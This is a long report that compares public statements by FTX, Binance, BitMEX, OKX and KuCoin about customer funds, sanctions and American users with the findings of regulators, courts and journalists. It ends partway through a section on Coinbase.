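Nine of the 13 claims were false when FTX made them, and only one was a promise that it later broke. Most of the claims are included here because regulators and prosecutors attacked them, so these figures don't measure how often FTX told the truth. They do show that customers mostly needed to know what was already happening to their money, rather than what FTX would do in the future.

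### How customers' money reached Alameda

One of the two ways Alameda obtained customers' money was through their bank transfers. When FTX.com opened, it had no account of its own for customers' dollars, so it told customers to wire money to accounts that Alameda controlled. Some of these were in the name of North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary whose name did not reveal the connection.

If a customer wired $10,000 to Alameda's bank account for deposit at FTX, an Alameda employee credited that amount in FTX's ledger, and the customer's screen showed the balance. The dollars usually stayed in Alameda's account, mixed with its own money, and Alameda could spend them. FTX's ledger tracked these deposits under the label "fiat@ftx", and the balance recorded there peaked at about $8 billion. FTX opened its own bank accounts for customer deposits by about August 2020, but it did not move the earlier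 deposits into them, and some customers kept wiring money to Alameda.

The other way was through Alameda's trading account on the exchange. FTX.com let customers borrow to trade, up to 20 times the value of their accounts. A customer with $50,000 could therefore hold a position worth $1 million, and a 5% fall in its price would wipe out the $50,000. To keep losses from going further, FTX's software checked accounts several times a minute and began selling a customer's position when the collateral fell too low. The CFTC describes four changes that freed Alameda from these limits:

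1. Programmers wrote an exemption into the code, so the software could never liquidate Alameda's positions.
2. A setting called "allow negative" let Alameda trade without having the funds in its account.
3. When Alameda reached its borrowing limit, Bankman-Fried told staff to raise it to a level it was unlikely ever to reach. Wang put the final limit at $65 billion in his trial testimony.
4. Alameda could withdraw what it borrowed and spend it outside FTX.

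Alameda was a market maker on FTX, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other customers can trade quickly. An exchange may have good reasons to give a market maker credit, but if the firm can borrow almost without limit, cannot be liquidated and can move the money elsewhere, the exchange has in effect given it customers' deposits. FTX held customers' coins in pooled wallets, so anything Alameda withdrew beyond its own assets came from other customers.

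The sums grew in spring 2022, when crypto prices crashed and lenders demanded repayment from Alameda. Alameda had put billions of dollars into investments it could not sell quickly, so it repaid lenders with FTX customers' money. By the middle of the year, its dollar debt to FTX was about $8 billion, more than FTX had ever earned. According to the complaint, Bankman-Fried then had executives move the debt to an account that did not carry Alameda's name. He later called it "our Korean friend's account".

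After the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that FTX had "basically" forgotten about the account that recorded the early deposits. The CFTC alleges that he had managed the account and discussed its balance with colleagues. This dispute mattered for his guilt, but it does not affect the table, because a statement that FTX kept customers' assets separate was false whether he was lying or had lost track.

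### The terms of service and the testimony to Congress

The terms of service came closest to a plain legal promise: "Title to your Digital Assets shall at all times remain with you." They also stated that customers controlled their coins and that none of the coins "shall or may be loaned to" FTX Trading, which operated FTX.com.

A careful reader could have found two gaps in the clause. It covered digital assets but not dollars, which made up most of what Alameda received through its bank accounts, and it ruled out loans to FTX Trading without naming Alameda. Neither gap makes the claim true, because Alameda also took coins, and customers who keep title to their coins have not agreed to let anyone else spend them.

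Bankman-Fried (2021), in *Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried*, told the House Financial Services Committee that FTX's automated risk systems kept customers' accounts from going net negative. As an example, he said the software had immediately started selling positions when prices fell suddenly the previous Friday. This may well have been accurate for ordinary customers, but it was false as a general claim because it left out the one account large enough to bankrupt the exchange.

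He also said that the design of platforms like FTX gave all investors equal access. But Alameda's orders bypassed part of the system and arrived several milliseconds before those of comparable traders, a large advantage in high-speed trading. Alameda saved more time because the software did not check whether Alameda had the money for an order.

Two months later, Bankman-Fried gave the Senate Agriculture Committee a document called *FTX's Key Principles for Ensuring Investor Protections on Digital-Asset Platforms* (Bankman-Fried, 2022, *Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried*). It sets out five sensible principles, all of which FTX violated: enough liquid assets to repay customers, secure custody, accurate records, risk management, and control of conflicts of interest.

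FTX's wording in the document was more guarded than on Twitter. It wrote that it separated customers' assets from its own "as a general principle" and that its reserves covered losses "under certain events and extreme scenarios". It did not say which events it meant, so the second claim is almost untestable. But FTX was specific about storage, stating that it kept only a small proportion of the coins it held itself in wallets connected to the internet, where thieves can reach them more easily. FTX's new management reported in April 2023 that the group had kept almost all of its coins in such wallets.

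The same document contained admissions that were more useful than its assurances. FTX disclosed that on most of its platforms it held the coins itself, without an outside custodian, and pooled customers' tokens in shared wallets. It acknowledged concerns that this made it easier for an exchange to misuse the coins, but argued that lawmakers should rely on audits and disclosure instead. The document's section on conflicts of interest did not mention Alameda, although outsiders knew that the same man owned both firms. A reader could see from this where theft would be possible and which company to ask about, though none of it proved theft.

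One part of the group did match its description. Bankman-Fried's testimony said that the derivatives business supervised by the CFTC had operated for nearly five years without losing customers' funds, and the CFTC's own complaint says that, to its knowledge, this business kept customers' money properly separate. His assurances were reliable for this business, which a regulator could inspect. He made similar assurances in the same testimony about the business where he controlled the evidence, and those were false.

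Investors in FTX fared no better than its customers, even though they could ask for documents that customers never saw. According to the SEC's *Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), FTX raised more than $1.8 billion from investors, including about $1.1 billion from about 90 US investors. The SEC (2022) alleged in its case against Ellison and Wang that investors bought their shares believing that FTX had appropriate controls.

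### The insurance fund and the FDIC letter

FTX said that an insurance fund protected customers against one another's losses. If a trader's position fell so fast that the losses exceeded the collateral, the fund would pay the difference. FTX showed the fund's size on its website, and in 2021 it tweeted that the fund held 5.25 million FTT, FTX's own token, worth over $100 million.

At the trial, Wang testified that the fund held no FTT and that the published figure did not match the one in FTX's database. Prosecutors showed the jury the code that updated it. The program took the day's trading volume, multiplied it by a random number close to 7,500 and divided the result by one billion. On a day with $15 billion of trading, the average that Bankman-Fried gave Congress, this comes to

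$15,000,000,000 × 7,500 / 1,000,000,000 = $112,500.

That is a believable daily change for a $100 million fund, and because the multiplier was random, the figure varied as a real one would. Someone who recorded it every day would have seen nothing suspicious. A better test was to ask for the address of the wallet holding the tokens, since anyone can look up a wallet's balance on a public blockchain. A refusal would have been informative, because the fund supposedly existed to reassure customers.

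The claim about deposit insurance was much easier to check. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, up to a limit, when an insured US bank fails. On July 20, 2022, Brett Harrison, the president of FTX US, tweeted that employers' direct deposits went into FDIC-insured bank accounts in users' names and that stocks were in "FDIC-insured and SIPC-insured brokerage accounts". SIPC is a separate body that protects customers of failed brokers. The FDIC does not insure brokerage accounts, and anyone could have confirmed this on its website.

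In an August letter, the FDIC demanded that FTX US remove such statements. The agency explained that FTX US was not insured and that FDIC insurance did not cover stocks or crypto. Harrison deleted the tweet and said he had not meant to mislead anyone. Bankman-Fried said publicly that FTX had no FDIC insurance.

The FDIC's letter showed that a senior FTX executive had misstated a basic customer protection. FTX corrected itself within days once an agency with legal power objected. The letter revealed nothing about Alameda, because the FDIC was enforcing a rule about the use of its name and had not examined the exchange's books. The FDIC sent letters to four other companies that day, so receiving one was weak evidence that a company was misusing deposits. A depositor who took the letter seriously would at least have learned that no government fund would pay if FTX itself lost the money.

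### The tweets of November 2022

On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. It listed $14.6 billion in assets as of June 30, much of it in FTT, a token issued by FTX. Alameda valued its FTT at the market price, though it owned so much that selling it would have driven the price down. The token's value also depended on the health of FTX, so it was poor security for a debt to FTX. On November 6, the chief executive of Binance, which had once invested in FTX, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and FTX customers began withdrawing their money in large numbers.

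In reply, Bankman-Fried tweeted on November 7, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." He added that FTX had enough to cover all client holdings, did not invest client assets "even in treasuries", and would continue to process withdrawals. The statements about holdings and investment were false because Alameda had spent the money months earlier. According to the CFTC, several people who saw drafts of the tweets worried that they were inaccurate or misleading. As staff added up the losses, their estimate of the shortfall rose from $1–2 billion to as much as $8 billion.

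FTX halted withdrawals at about 4 p.m. on November 8, and Bankman-Fried deleted the tweet about an hour later. The promise to keep paying had lasted less than two days. Although worded as a commitment, it depended entirely on the accompanying false claim that FTX had the money. The group filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

### What outsiders could have tested

Outsiders could have conclusively tested the claim about deposit insurance, but not most of the other false claims in the table. Alameda's exemptions were in private code, the location of customers' dollars was in bank records, and a blockchain does not show whether the key to a wallet is kept offline.

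Customers could test FTX themselves by withdrawing their money, and for three and a half years FTX paid them. A successful withdrawal showed that FTX could pay that customer on that day, but not that it could pay everyone. An exchange with $8 billion missing can meet ordinary withdrawals as long as new deposits keep arriving. A proof of reserves that also counted what FTX owed its customers would have been more informative. Customers who wired dollars could also have noticed that the recipient was not FTX, which was a reason to ask questions, though some honest companies use payment agents too.

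FTX's most easily checked claim was true. Each week it announced how much FTT it had bought and destroyed, and anyone could see the transactions on the blockchain. According to the CFTC, the purchases were meant to raise the value of the remaining tokens, of which Alameda owned a large share. The purchases would therefore have made FTX look trustworthy to someone who judged it by its verifiable promises, even though they helped hide Alameda's weakness.

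Some insiders raised concerns about FTX before it collapsed. The bankruptcy court's examiner, Robert Cleary, found that FTX had paid more than $25 million to six whistleblowers, according to The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024). DL News' *FTX paid $25m to whistleblowers before bankruptcy* reports seven whistleblowers and lists the central problem, the mixing of customer and company funds, among their allegations. FTX settled the complaints, and customers did not hear of them.

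### What the audits covered

Audits should be hard for a dishonest company to obtain, but FTX obtained them anyway. The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) against the accounting firm Prager Metis records that the firm took on FTX's audit in February 2021. Another firm, Armanino, audited FTX US. FTX advertised its successful audit but did not publish the accounts, so customers could not read what the auditors had examined.

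The SEC alleged that Prager Metis wrongly claimed that two of its audit reports met professional standards, and that it had not understood the risk FTX's relationship with Alameda created. The firm settled without admitting the allegations. Its reports did not alert anyone to the missing deposits.

FTX's new chief executive, John Ray, told the bankruptcy court that no one had audited Alameda, where much of the customers' money had gone. Bankman-Fried had called Alameda "unauditable" in an internal message that Ray's team later published, joking that staff sometimes found $50 million they had lost track of. Fortune (2023) reported that the team found a "pervasive lack of records" at FTX, which did not have a full list of its employees. Ray, who had overseen Enron's bankruptcy, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

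Backdated paperwork could also have misled an honest auditor. The examiner alleged that Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, helped create a backdated agreement under which Alameda acted as FTX's payment agent, according to Protos' *We read the 230-page investigation into FTX so you don't have to* (2024). The statement that FTX had passed an audit was therefore true but weak evidence for an outsider. It would have been stronger if FTX had published the accounts and the audit had covered Alameda.

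### The conviction and the appeal

The jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. The charges included defrauding FTX's customers and investors and Alameda's lenders. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. According to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026), Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at the trial.

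On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that Kaplan should have let him show that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. The Second Circuit appeals court rejected this argument on June 12, 2026, and upheld the conviction. It held that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money" to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it, according to the opinion quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The court also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

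Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and no decision had appeared by early December. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* describes the two issues he raised: whether jurors in such cases should hear evidence about victims' losses, and whether the forfeiture is unconstitutionally large. Neither issue concerns whether Alameda had the customers' money while FTX was telling them it was safe, so a ruling in his favor or a pardon would not change the entries in the table.

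## Binance: compliance statements before and after the 2023 settlements

Binance, whose plan to sell FTT sped up the run on FTX, had also been making public assurances, mostly about whom it served and how it screened them rather than whether customers' deposits were safe. On November 21, 2023, the company pleaded guilty to breaking US laws on money laundering, registration and sanctions. It settled the same day with the CFTC and two Treasury agencies: the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which fights money laundering, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions. CFTC commissioner Johnson (2023) pointed out that month, in *Beyond Policing for Fraud*, that the CFTC did not accuse Binance of fraud.

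Investigators obtained Binance's internal messages, so a checker can compare what the company claimed before its 2023 guilty plea with what its managers were writing at the time. Binance made new promises as a result of the plea, but the evidence on whether it kept them is weaker because it comes mostly from journalists and Binance itself.

### What Binance claimed from 2018 to 2021

| Claim | Audience and date | Type | What investigators found | Outcome |
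|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance "may restrict or deny" service to sanctioned countries | Terms of use, May 2018 | Practice | Nothing could contradict "may" | Untestable |
| It will not do business with sanctioned people or countries "under any conditions" | Compliance policy, mid-2018 | Commitment | Managers knowingly kept Iranian customers | Broken |
| It blocks internet addresses in sanctioned countries | A financial institution, June 2018 | Practice | The claim misrepresented its controls | False |
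| It cannot serve any US person | Terms of use, June 2019 | Practice | About 18% of customers were American a year later | False |
| It blocks users it determines are in the US | A state regulator, August 2019 | Practice | It let users declare that they were not American | False |
| Customers who have not verified their identity will only be able to withdraw by October 19, 2021 | Public announcement, August 2021 | Dated promise | They could trade until May 2022 | Kept late |

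As with FTX, regulators chose which claims to examine, so the table does not measure Binance's general honesty. It does show that wording affects whether a claim can be checked against later conduct. Because the terms of use said "may", they committed Binance to nothing, but the compliance policy Binance issued soon afterwards contained a firm promise that investigators could show it had broken.

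Binance's own figures contradicted its claim about Americans, which several other exchanges also made. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), monthly reports to Binance's founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, put the American share of customers at 19.9% in January 2020 and 17.8% that June. Binance said in September 2019 that it had begun blocking people by internet address, but visitors from American addresses could keep trading if they clicked on a pop-up to declare that they were not US persons.

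The identity checks had a similar gap. Until August 2021, a customer could open an account with only an email address and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023). Criminals split up their money to stay below the limit. For example, BestMixer, a service that hid where coins came from, moved more than $40 million in thousands of transactions of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin.

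Binance closed this gap about seven months later than it had promised. On August 20, 2021, it announced that all users had to verify their identity and that existing customers who had not done so by October 19 could only withdraw funds. The court found that Binance did not impose the restriction on time and had verified only 30–40% of its customers by February 2022. Unverified customers could still trade until May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

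### What Binance's managers wrote

Internal messages show that these were not honest mistakes. On August 3, 2018, weeks after Binance issued its policy against dealing with sanctioned countries, its chief compliance officer told an employee that Binance still supported Iranian customers but that this "has to be done non-openly". In September his deputy wrote that Zhao kept saying compliance was there "to make Binance APPEAR compliant". Both messages appear in OFAC's settlement notice (2023).

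The deputy's account of what Zhao said is weaker evidence than Zhao's own words, but those support the same conclusion. In October 2020, an employee told Zhao that an American trading firm was using Binance.com. In a reply that FinCEN quotes, Zhao told staff to warn the firm not to connect from a US address and added, "Don't leave anything in writing."

Binance made the most effort for its biggest customers. In 2019 the traders in its VIP program accounted for between two-thirds and three-quarters of trading revenue, and in October 2020 a single American customer was responsible for 12% of all trading. Managers met in the summer of 2019 to plan how to keep such customers:

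- If a firm had already submitted American documents, staff would privately ask it for new ones showing an offshore company.
- If it had not, staff would encourage it to use a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country.

The court found that Zhao also directed staff to replace "U.S." with "UNKWN" in parts of the customer database. The next internal report no longer listed the United States, so an employee or auditor checking the company's claim against it would have found nothing wrong.

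### The reports Binance never filed

US law required Binance to report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more to FinCEN, generally within 30 days. Binance filed none of these reports from its launch in July 2017 until July 2023. FinCEN identified well over 100,000 transactions that Binance should have reported, some of them linked to ransomware, terrorist groups and the sale of child sexual abuse material. Binance's chief compliance officer told colleagues that senior management's policy was never to report anything.

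Binance often helped investigators who approached it, and FinCEN credits it for this. A company can therefore truthfully say that it works with law enforcement even if it withholds the suspicious activity reports that investigators would use to decide where to look. Customers could not have noticed that reports were missing, because US law keeps them confidential.

Outsiders could test the identity checks much more easily, by trying to open an account. In April 2020, compliance staff at a company considering a partnership with Binance opened accounts with an Iranian internet address and an Iranian home address. This simple test revealed more than the first independent review of Binance's anti-money-laundering program a month earlier. The reviewers looked at 31 accounts, tested no transactions and left out every customer who had not gone through identity checks.

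### What Binance admitted

Binance admitted only the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department, which cover conduct up to October 2022. It neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings. According to the department's summary of the main facts behind the plea, Binance announced that it would block American customers but then worked to keep many of them, never filed a suspicious activity report, and willfully caused more than $898 million of trades between users in the United States and Iran.

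The court order in the CFTC's case prohibits Binance and Zhao from publicly denying its findings, as SEC settlements once did, so their silence is only weak evidence that the findings are true. The other evidence is still strong, partly because it includes incriminating messages that Binance itself handed over to OFAC.

OFAC and the Justice Department give different totals for Binance's sanctions violations. OFAC counted 1,667,153 transactions worth about $706 million, involving Iran, Syria, Cuba and several other places. The Justice Department's total is $898 million, even though it covers only Iran and a shorter period, so the two agencies must have counted differently. A checker should quote one figure with its definition and not add the two together.

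### Why the penalties come to $4.3 billion

Binance had to pay the four authorities a total of $4.3 billion. The penalties they announced add up to about $11.4 billion, but each authority gave credit for money that Binance paid to the others.

Binance agreed to pay the Justice Department $4,316,126,163 through a forfeiture of about $2.51 billion and a fine of about $1.81 billion. The department agreed to credit roughly $1.8 billion of this toward the three other settlements.

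| Regulator | Announced amount | Credited or suspended | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | $3.4 billion | $2.47 billion credited, $150 million suspended | $780 million |
| CFTC | $2.7 billion | $1.85 billion credited | $850 million |
| OFAC | $969 million | $899 million credited | $70 million |

The amounts left to pay add up to $1.7 billion, close to the Justice Department's credit. They are part of the $4.3 billion total, which FinCEN confirms includes its own penalty. Binance owes the suspended $150 million only if FinCEN decides that the company has broken its undertakings.

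Individuals faced separate penalties. Zhao had to pay the CFTC $150 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Enters Order Against Binance and Former CEO, Zhao* (2023). Samuel Lim, the former chief compliance officer, agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle charges that included aiding and abetting Binance's violations (CFTC, 2023).

### The promises Binance made in the settlements

Binance had begun to reform before it pleaded guilty. OFAC credited it with requiring identity checks for all users, hiring outside firms to screen customers and setting up two teams to work with law enforcement. FinCEN gave these changes less weight, because the most important ones came only after the authorities had started investigating.

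The settlements added new commitments, some of them with deadlines:

| Commitment | Evidence by December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao will step down as chief executive | He resigned in November 2023 | Kept |
| Binance will hire independent monitors | Two were in place by 2025 | Kept |
| It will stop trading monero, a coin that conceals who pays whom | It removed monero in February 2024 | Kept |
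| A consultant will review transactions from 2018 to 2022 for missed reports by May 2025 | The report goes to FinCEN and Binance | Not established |
| It will remove remaining American users and certify this every year | The certificates go to FinCEN | Not established |
| It will run effective controls against money laundering and sanctions evasion | Conflicting reports and an open investigation | Not established |

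Binance kept the three commitments that outsiders could easily check, which were also the easiest to keep because each needed only one decision. The remaining commitments matter more for preventing money laundering, but Binance sends evidence of its compliance to regulators and monitors, who do not normally publish it. The settlements therefore made Binance much easier to supervise, but the public cannot judge its compliance much more easily than before. A FinCEN demand for the suspended $150 million would clearly indicate a breach. The lack of a demand is weaker evidence of compliance, because FinCEN alone decides whether to make one.

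### What "direct exposure" leaves out

Binance has published its own figure as evidence that it reformed, saying that its direct exposure to major illicit categories fell by 96% between January 2023 and June 2025.

Direct exposure covers coins that move directly between an exchange and a wallet that analysts have linked to crime. Launderers can avoid the measure by sending coins through another wallet first. Suppose that in the first month an exchange receives $100 million directly from criminals' wallets and another $100 million through intermediate wallets. Two years later, it receives $4 million directly and $196 million through intermediate wallets. Its direct exposure has fallen by 96%, but it still receives $200 million of criminal money.

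A theft in February 2025 shows why the extra step matters. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit and sent large sums through THORChain, a service that swaps one digital currency for another. Over ten days, five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million in ether from THORChain, according to an analysis by the firm ChainArgos for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). There is no evidence that the hackers controlled these accounts, and the ether had probably changed owners during the swaps. Deposits like these would not normally count as direct exposure to the theft, because they came from a swapping service. The head of ChainArgos argued that even a bad screening tool should have caught them.

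The measure also counts only transfers from wallets that analysts have identified as criminal. It misses transfers between two Binance customers, which never appear on a blockchain because Binance records them only in its own ledger. The comparison starts in January 2023, ten months before the plea, so part of the fall may have come before the promises that the figure is meant to support.

Violations can be serious even when they make up a small share of an exchange's trading. The trades between American users and users in sanctioned places that led to OFAC's penalty made up less than 0.0028% of Binance's trading volume. OFAC treated the small share as a mitigating factor but still called the conduct egregious. At an exchange that handles trillions of dollars a year, a tiny percentage can be hundreds of millions of dollars.

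The 96% figure could still be correct. Mandatory identity checks and better screening would probably drive away criminals who had been sending money openly, causing a large fall in direct exposure.

### Huione and the leaked accounts

In November 2025, ICIJ directly challenged Binance's claim that it had changed. ICIJ traced at least $408 million that went from Huione Group to customer accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025, after the guilty plea. Chinese crime gangs used Huione, a Cambodian financial firm, to launder the proceeds of scams and human trafficking.

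Reporters took three of Huione's wallet addresses from one of its financial reports. They followed payments in tether, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to the deposit addresses that Binance assigns to customers, and then to the large wallets where Binance pools customers' money. Anyone can repeat most of this work with public data. The result is a minimum, because Huione may have used other addresses.

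The US government, through FinCEN, first publicly named Huione as a money-laundering concern on May 1, 2025, about ten months into the twelve-month period. ICIJ found that the payments continued after that at much the same pace, roughly $1 million a day. At that rate, they would total more than $70 million by mid-July. These later payments are the most damaging to Binance because it had an official warning by then.

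Binance replied that it cannot block incoming deposits and that its compliance department investigates users who deal with Huione. Blockchains do let anyone send coins to any address, but an exchange can freeze the money once it arrives. When ICIJ asked whether Binance had frozen funds or closed accounts, the company did not give details. The blockchain data show that the money arrived but not what Binance did next.

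The 96% fall and the $408 million can both be accurate. Huione's payments went directly to Binance accounts, but whether they count as illicit exposure depends on when analysts labeled Huione's wallets and which categories Binance included.

ICIJ also saw two customer files that Binance had given to police in Minnesota. One was for a 24-year-old woman in a rural village in Myanmar whose account moved $2 million in nine months. Binance had recorded her name and address, as it had promised to do for every customer, so someone checking only whether Binance verifies its customers would have counted this as a success. But the file contained nothing about where the money came from, which the plea also required Binance to find out. A former prosecutor who reviewed both files thought that criminals had probably opened the accounts in other people's names or forced trafficking victims to open them.

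In December 2025, the Financial Times reported on leaked Binance data covering 13 suspicious accounts that had moved about $1.7 billion since 2021, including $144 million after the plea. Binance answered that it had strict controls and did not tolerate illicit activity. The leak is good evidence that some suspicious accounts stayed open after the plea, but the accounts were selected because they looked bad, so they cannot show how common such accounts were. Less than a tenth of the money moved after the plea, which fits both Binance's claim that it had improved and the newspaper's finding that gaps remained.

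### Zhao's sentence and pardon

Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. He paid a $50 million fine, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Trump told a reporter that many people thought Zhao was not guilty of anything and that what he did was "not even a crime".

Zhao's pardon does not change the entries for 2018 to 2021. It lifts the legal consequences of his conviction, but it does not withdraw his admissions in court, alter the messages he and his colleagues wrote, or cancel Binance's own plea. The SEC's 2025 decision to drop its separate lawsuit against Binance does not change the entries either, because they rest on other agencies' findings.

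The pardon and the dropped case make it harder to judge Binance's conduct after 2023. The Justice Department disbanded its crypto enforcement unit and said it would stop pursuing trading platforms for their users' crimes, according to ICIJ. If prosecutors bring fewer cases, the absence of a case is weaker evidence of how a company behaved.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an exchange is breaking the law. If prosecutors charge half of all offenders and never charge an innocent company, then out of 100 such exchanges, 25 offenders and 50 innocent companies will face no charges. The chance that an uncharged exchange is breaking the law is therefore 25 / 75, or 33%. If prosecutors charge only a tenth of offenders, the chance is 45 / 95, or 47%, barely below the reader's initial estimate. By the same logic, an apparently clean record after 2025 is weaker evidence of compliance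 than the same record in 2023.

### The monitors and the investigations of 2026

The Justice Department's monitor has a three-year term and FinCEN's has a five-year term, both starting when Binance hired the monitor. FinCEN can extend its term by up to a year. Unless FinCEN ends it early, its monitorship will last until at least late 2028.

In 2025, Binance complained about the "inefficient and costly burdens" of the monitors, and Bloomberg reported that September that the company was close to a deal with the Justice Department to end outside oversight. Daodu (2026) reported in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* that a year later Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor.

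By then federal prosecutors in Manhattan were investigating whether Binance had violated sanctions on Iran by failing to stop certain transactions. In September 2026 they applied to seize $61 million at Binance that they said came from black-market sales of Iranian oil. On October 9 Tysen Duva, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, confirmed to Bloomberg that the department was also reviewing whether Binance had complied with the 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). He did not say Binance had violated the settlement. Prosecutors had not accused the company or its employees of wrongdoing, and the investigation could end without charges. Binance said it was continuing to strengthen its controls and would cooperate.

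The investigation is more informative than it would have been in 2023, because it began under an administration that had said it would bring fewer cases against exchanges. Politics may still influence its outcome. Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance* reports that a group of Democratic senators had already asked the Treasury and the Justice Department about their oversight of Binance, citing reports of Iranian sanctions evasion and of the exchange's ties to members of the Trump administration.

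In July, PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that a change in Binance's policy on cooperating with law enforcement had frustrated police. If the new policy makes it harder for police to get information, it reverses one of the improvements that OFAC credited in 2023.

*Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (International Business Times, December 1, 2026) described company records showing that Binance had known of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed an executive. Binance eventually referred its findings to the Justice Department, whereas before 2023 it often failed to act on warning signs. However, the records suggest that it was slow to act.

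## One claim made by several exchanges: no American customers

FTX and Binance both made false statements, but like Enron, they are famous because they ended badly. Studying only companies that ended badly cannot show whether the same statements help distinguish dishonest exchanges from honest ones.

One way to reduce this problem is to follow a single claim across several companies and compare them with companies that did not make it. Many exchanges have claimed not to serve Americans. The claim is testable because it is false if Americans trade there with the exchange's knowledge. Exchanges also have an incentive to make it, since an exchange that turns Americans away largely avoids the duties that US law imposes. In the CFTC's *Release Number 8884-24* (2024), the agency's head of enforcement, Ian McGinley, called falsely making this claim part of a "now-familiar playbook" among offshore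 exchanges.

### What BitMEX, OKX and KuCoin said and admitted

BitMEX, a crypto derivatives exchange, announced in 2015 that it was leaving the US market. It began to block customers with American internet addresses, but it checked each customer only once, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. HDR Global Trading Limited* (2024). Anyone who passed the check from abroad or through a VPN could then trade from the United States. In September 2018, BitMEX's own records listed thousands of accounts that had American locations and could trade. The company also ran part of its business from an office in Manhattan, and in May 2018 it parked three rented Lamborghinis outside a crypto conference there. FinCEN found that senior managers sometimes altered customer records to hide customers' locations.

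BitMEX settled with FinCEN and the CFTC in August 2021 for $100 million, of which the agencies suspended $20 million. On July 10, 2024, the company pleaded guilty to willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. A judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*. Prosecutors had asked for more than $400 million, as Baker McKenzie's *BitMEX Fined Additional $100 Million for Flouting U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* (2025) notes. President Trump pardoned the company and its founders in March 2025.

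OKX has had an official policy against American customers since 2017. American customers still traded more than $1 trillion on the exchange between 2018 and early 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. In April 2023, an OKX employee told a potential customer in the United States how to pass the identity check: "you could just put a random country and it should go through".

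Much of the trading came from large firms. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Aux Cayes Fintech Co. Ltd* (2025), describes one institution that traded about $1.2 trillion from 2019 to 2023. OKX knew that large American institutions controlled some of the foreign-incorporated companies it accepted as customers. Checking only where customers were incorporated would have missed these companies, so the entry for this claim has to define "American" before the search begins.

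OKX pleaded guilty on February 24, 2025, to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. It agreed to forfeit $420.3 million and pay a fine of about $84.4 million. Its lawyer emphasized that the settlement included no money laundering charges, according to Claims Journal's *OKX to Pay $500 Million After Guilty Plea for Crypto Crime* (2025).

KuCoin gave two potential investors different figures for its American customers. In May 2018 it told one that about 17% of its customers were in the United States, more than in any other country. In January 2022 it gave the other figures showing no American customers, with "South America" as its largest market at 18.4%. The second investor put in about $8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Flashdot Limited* (2024).

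A month after giving the second investor those figures, a KuCoin representative answered a question on Reddit about American rules. The representative wrote that KuCoin served only countries on its identity-check list, which did not include the United States, "in order to comply with all applicable laws and regulations". The representative added that users could still trade as normal without the check, subject to a withdrawal limit. KuCoin's terms of use at the time excluded residents of "high risk" jurisdictions but did not name any, so nobody could check KuCoin's conduct against them. KuCoin named the United States only in May 2023, after it had learned of a criminal investigation. That September it told American visitors in a notice on its home page that it did not serve them, but they could still log in and use their accounts.

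On January 27, 2025, KuCoin's operating company pleaded guilty to the same offense as OKX. It agreed to forfeit $184.5 million and pay a fine of about $112.9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*. The plea papers, which include the *External Compliance Consultant Framework* (2025), list smaller payments of $179.2 million and $67.9 million and mention a planned parallel settlement with the CFTC. A checker who quotes either pair should say which document it comes from.

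### Exchanges that openly served Americans

Coinbase, an American company that has held New York licenses since January 2017, never claimed to exclude Americans. It has marketed itself as the most trusted place to buy crypto, but its compliance was poor for years. In January 2023 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) and to spend another $50 million on compliance within two years.

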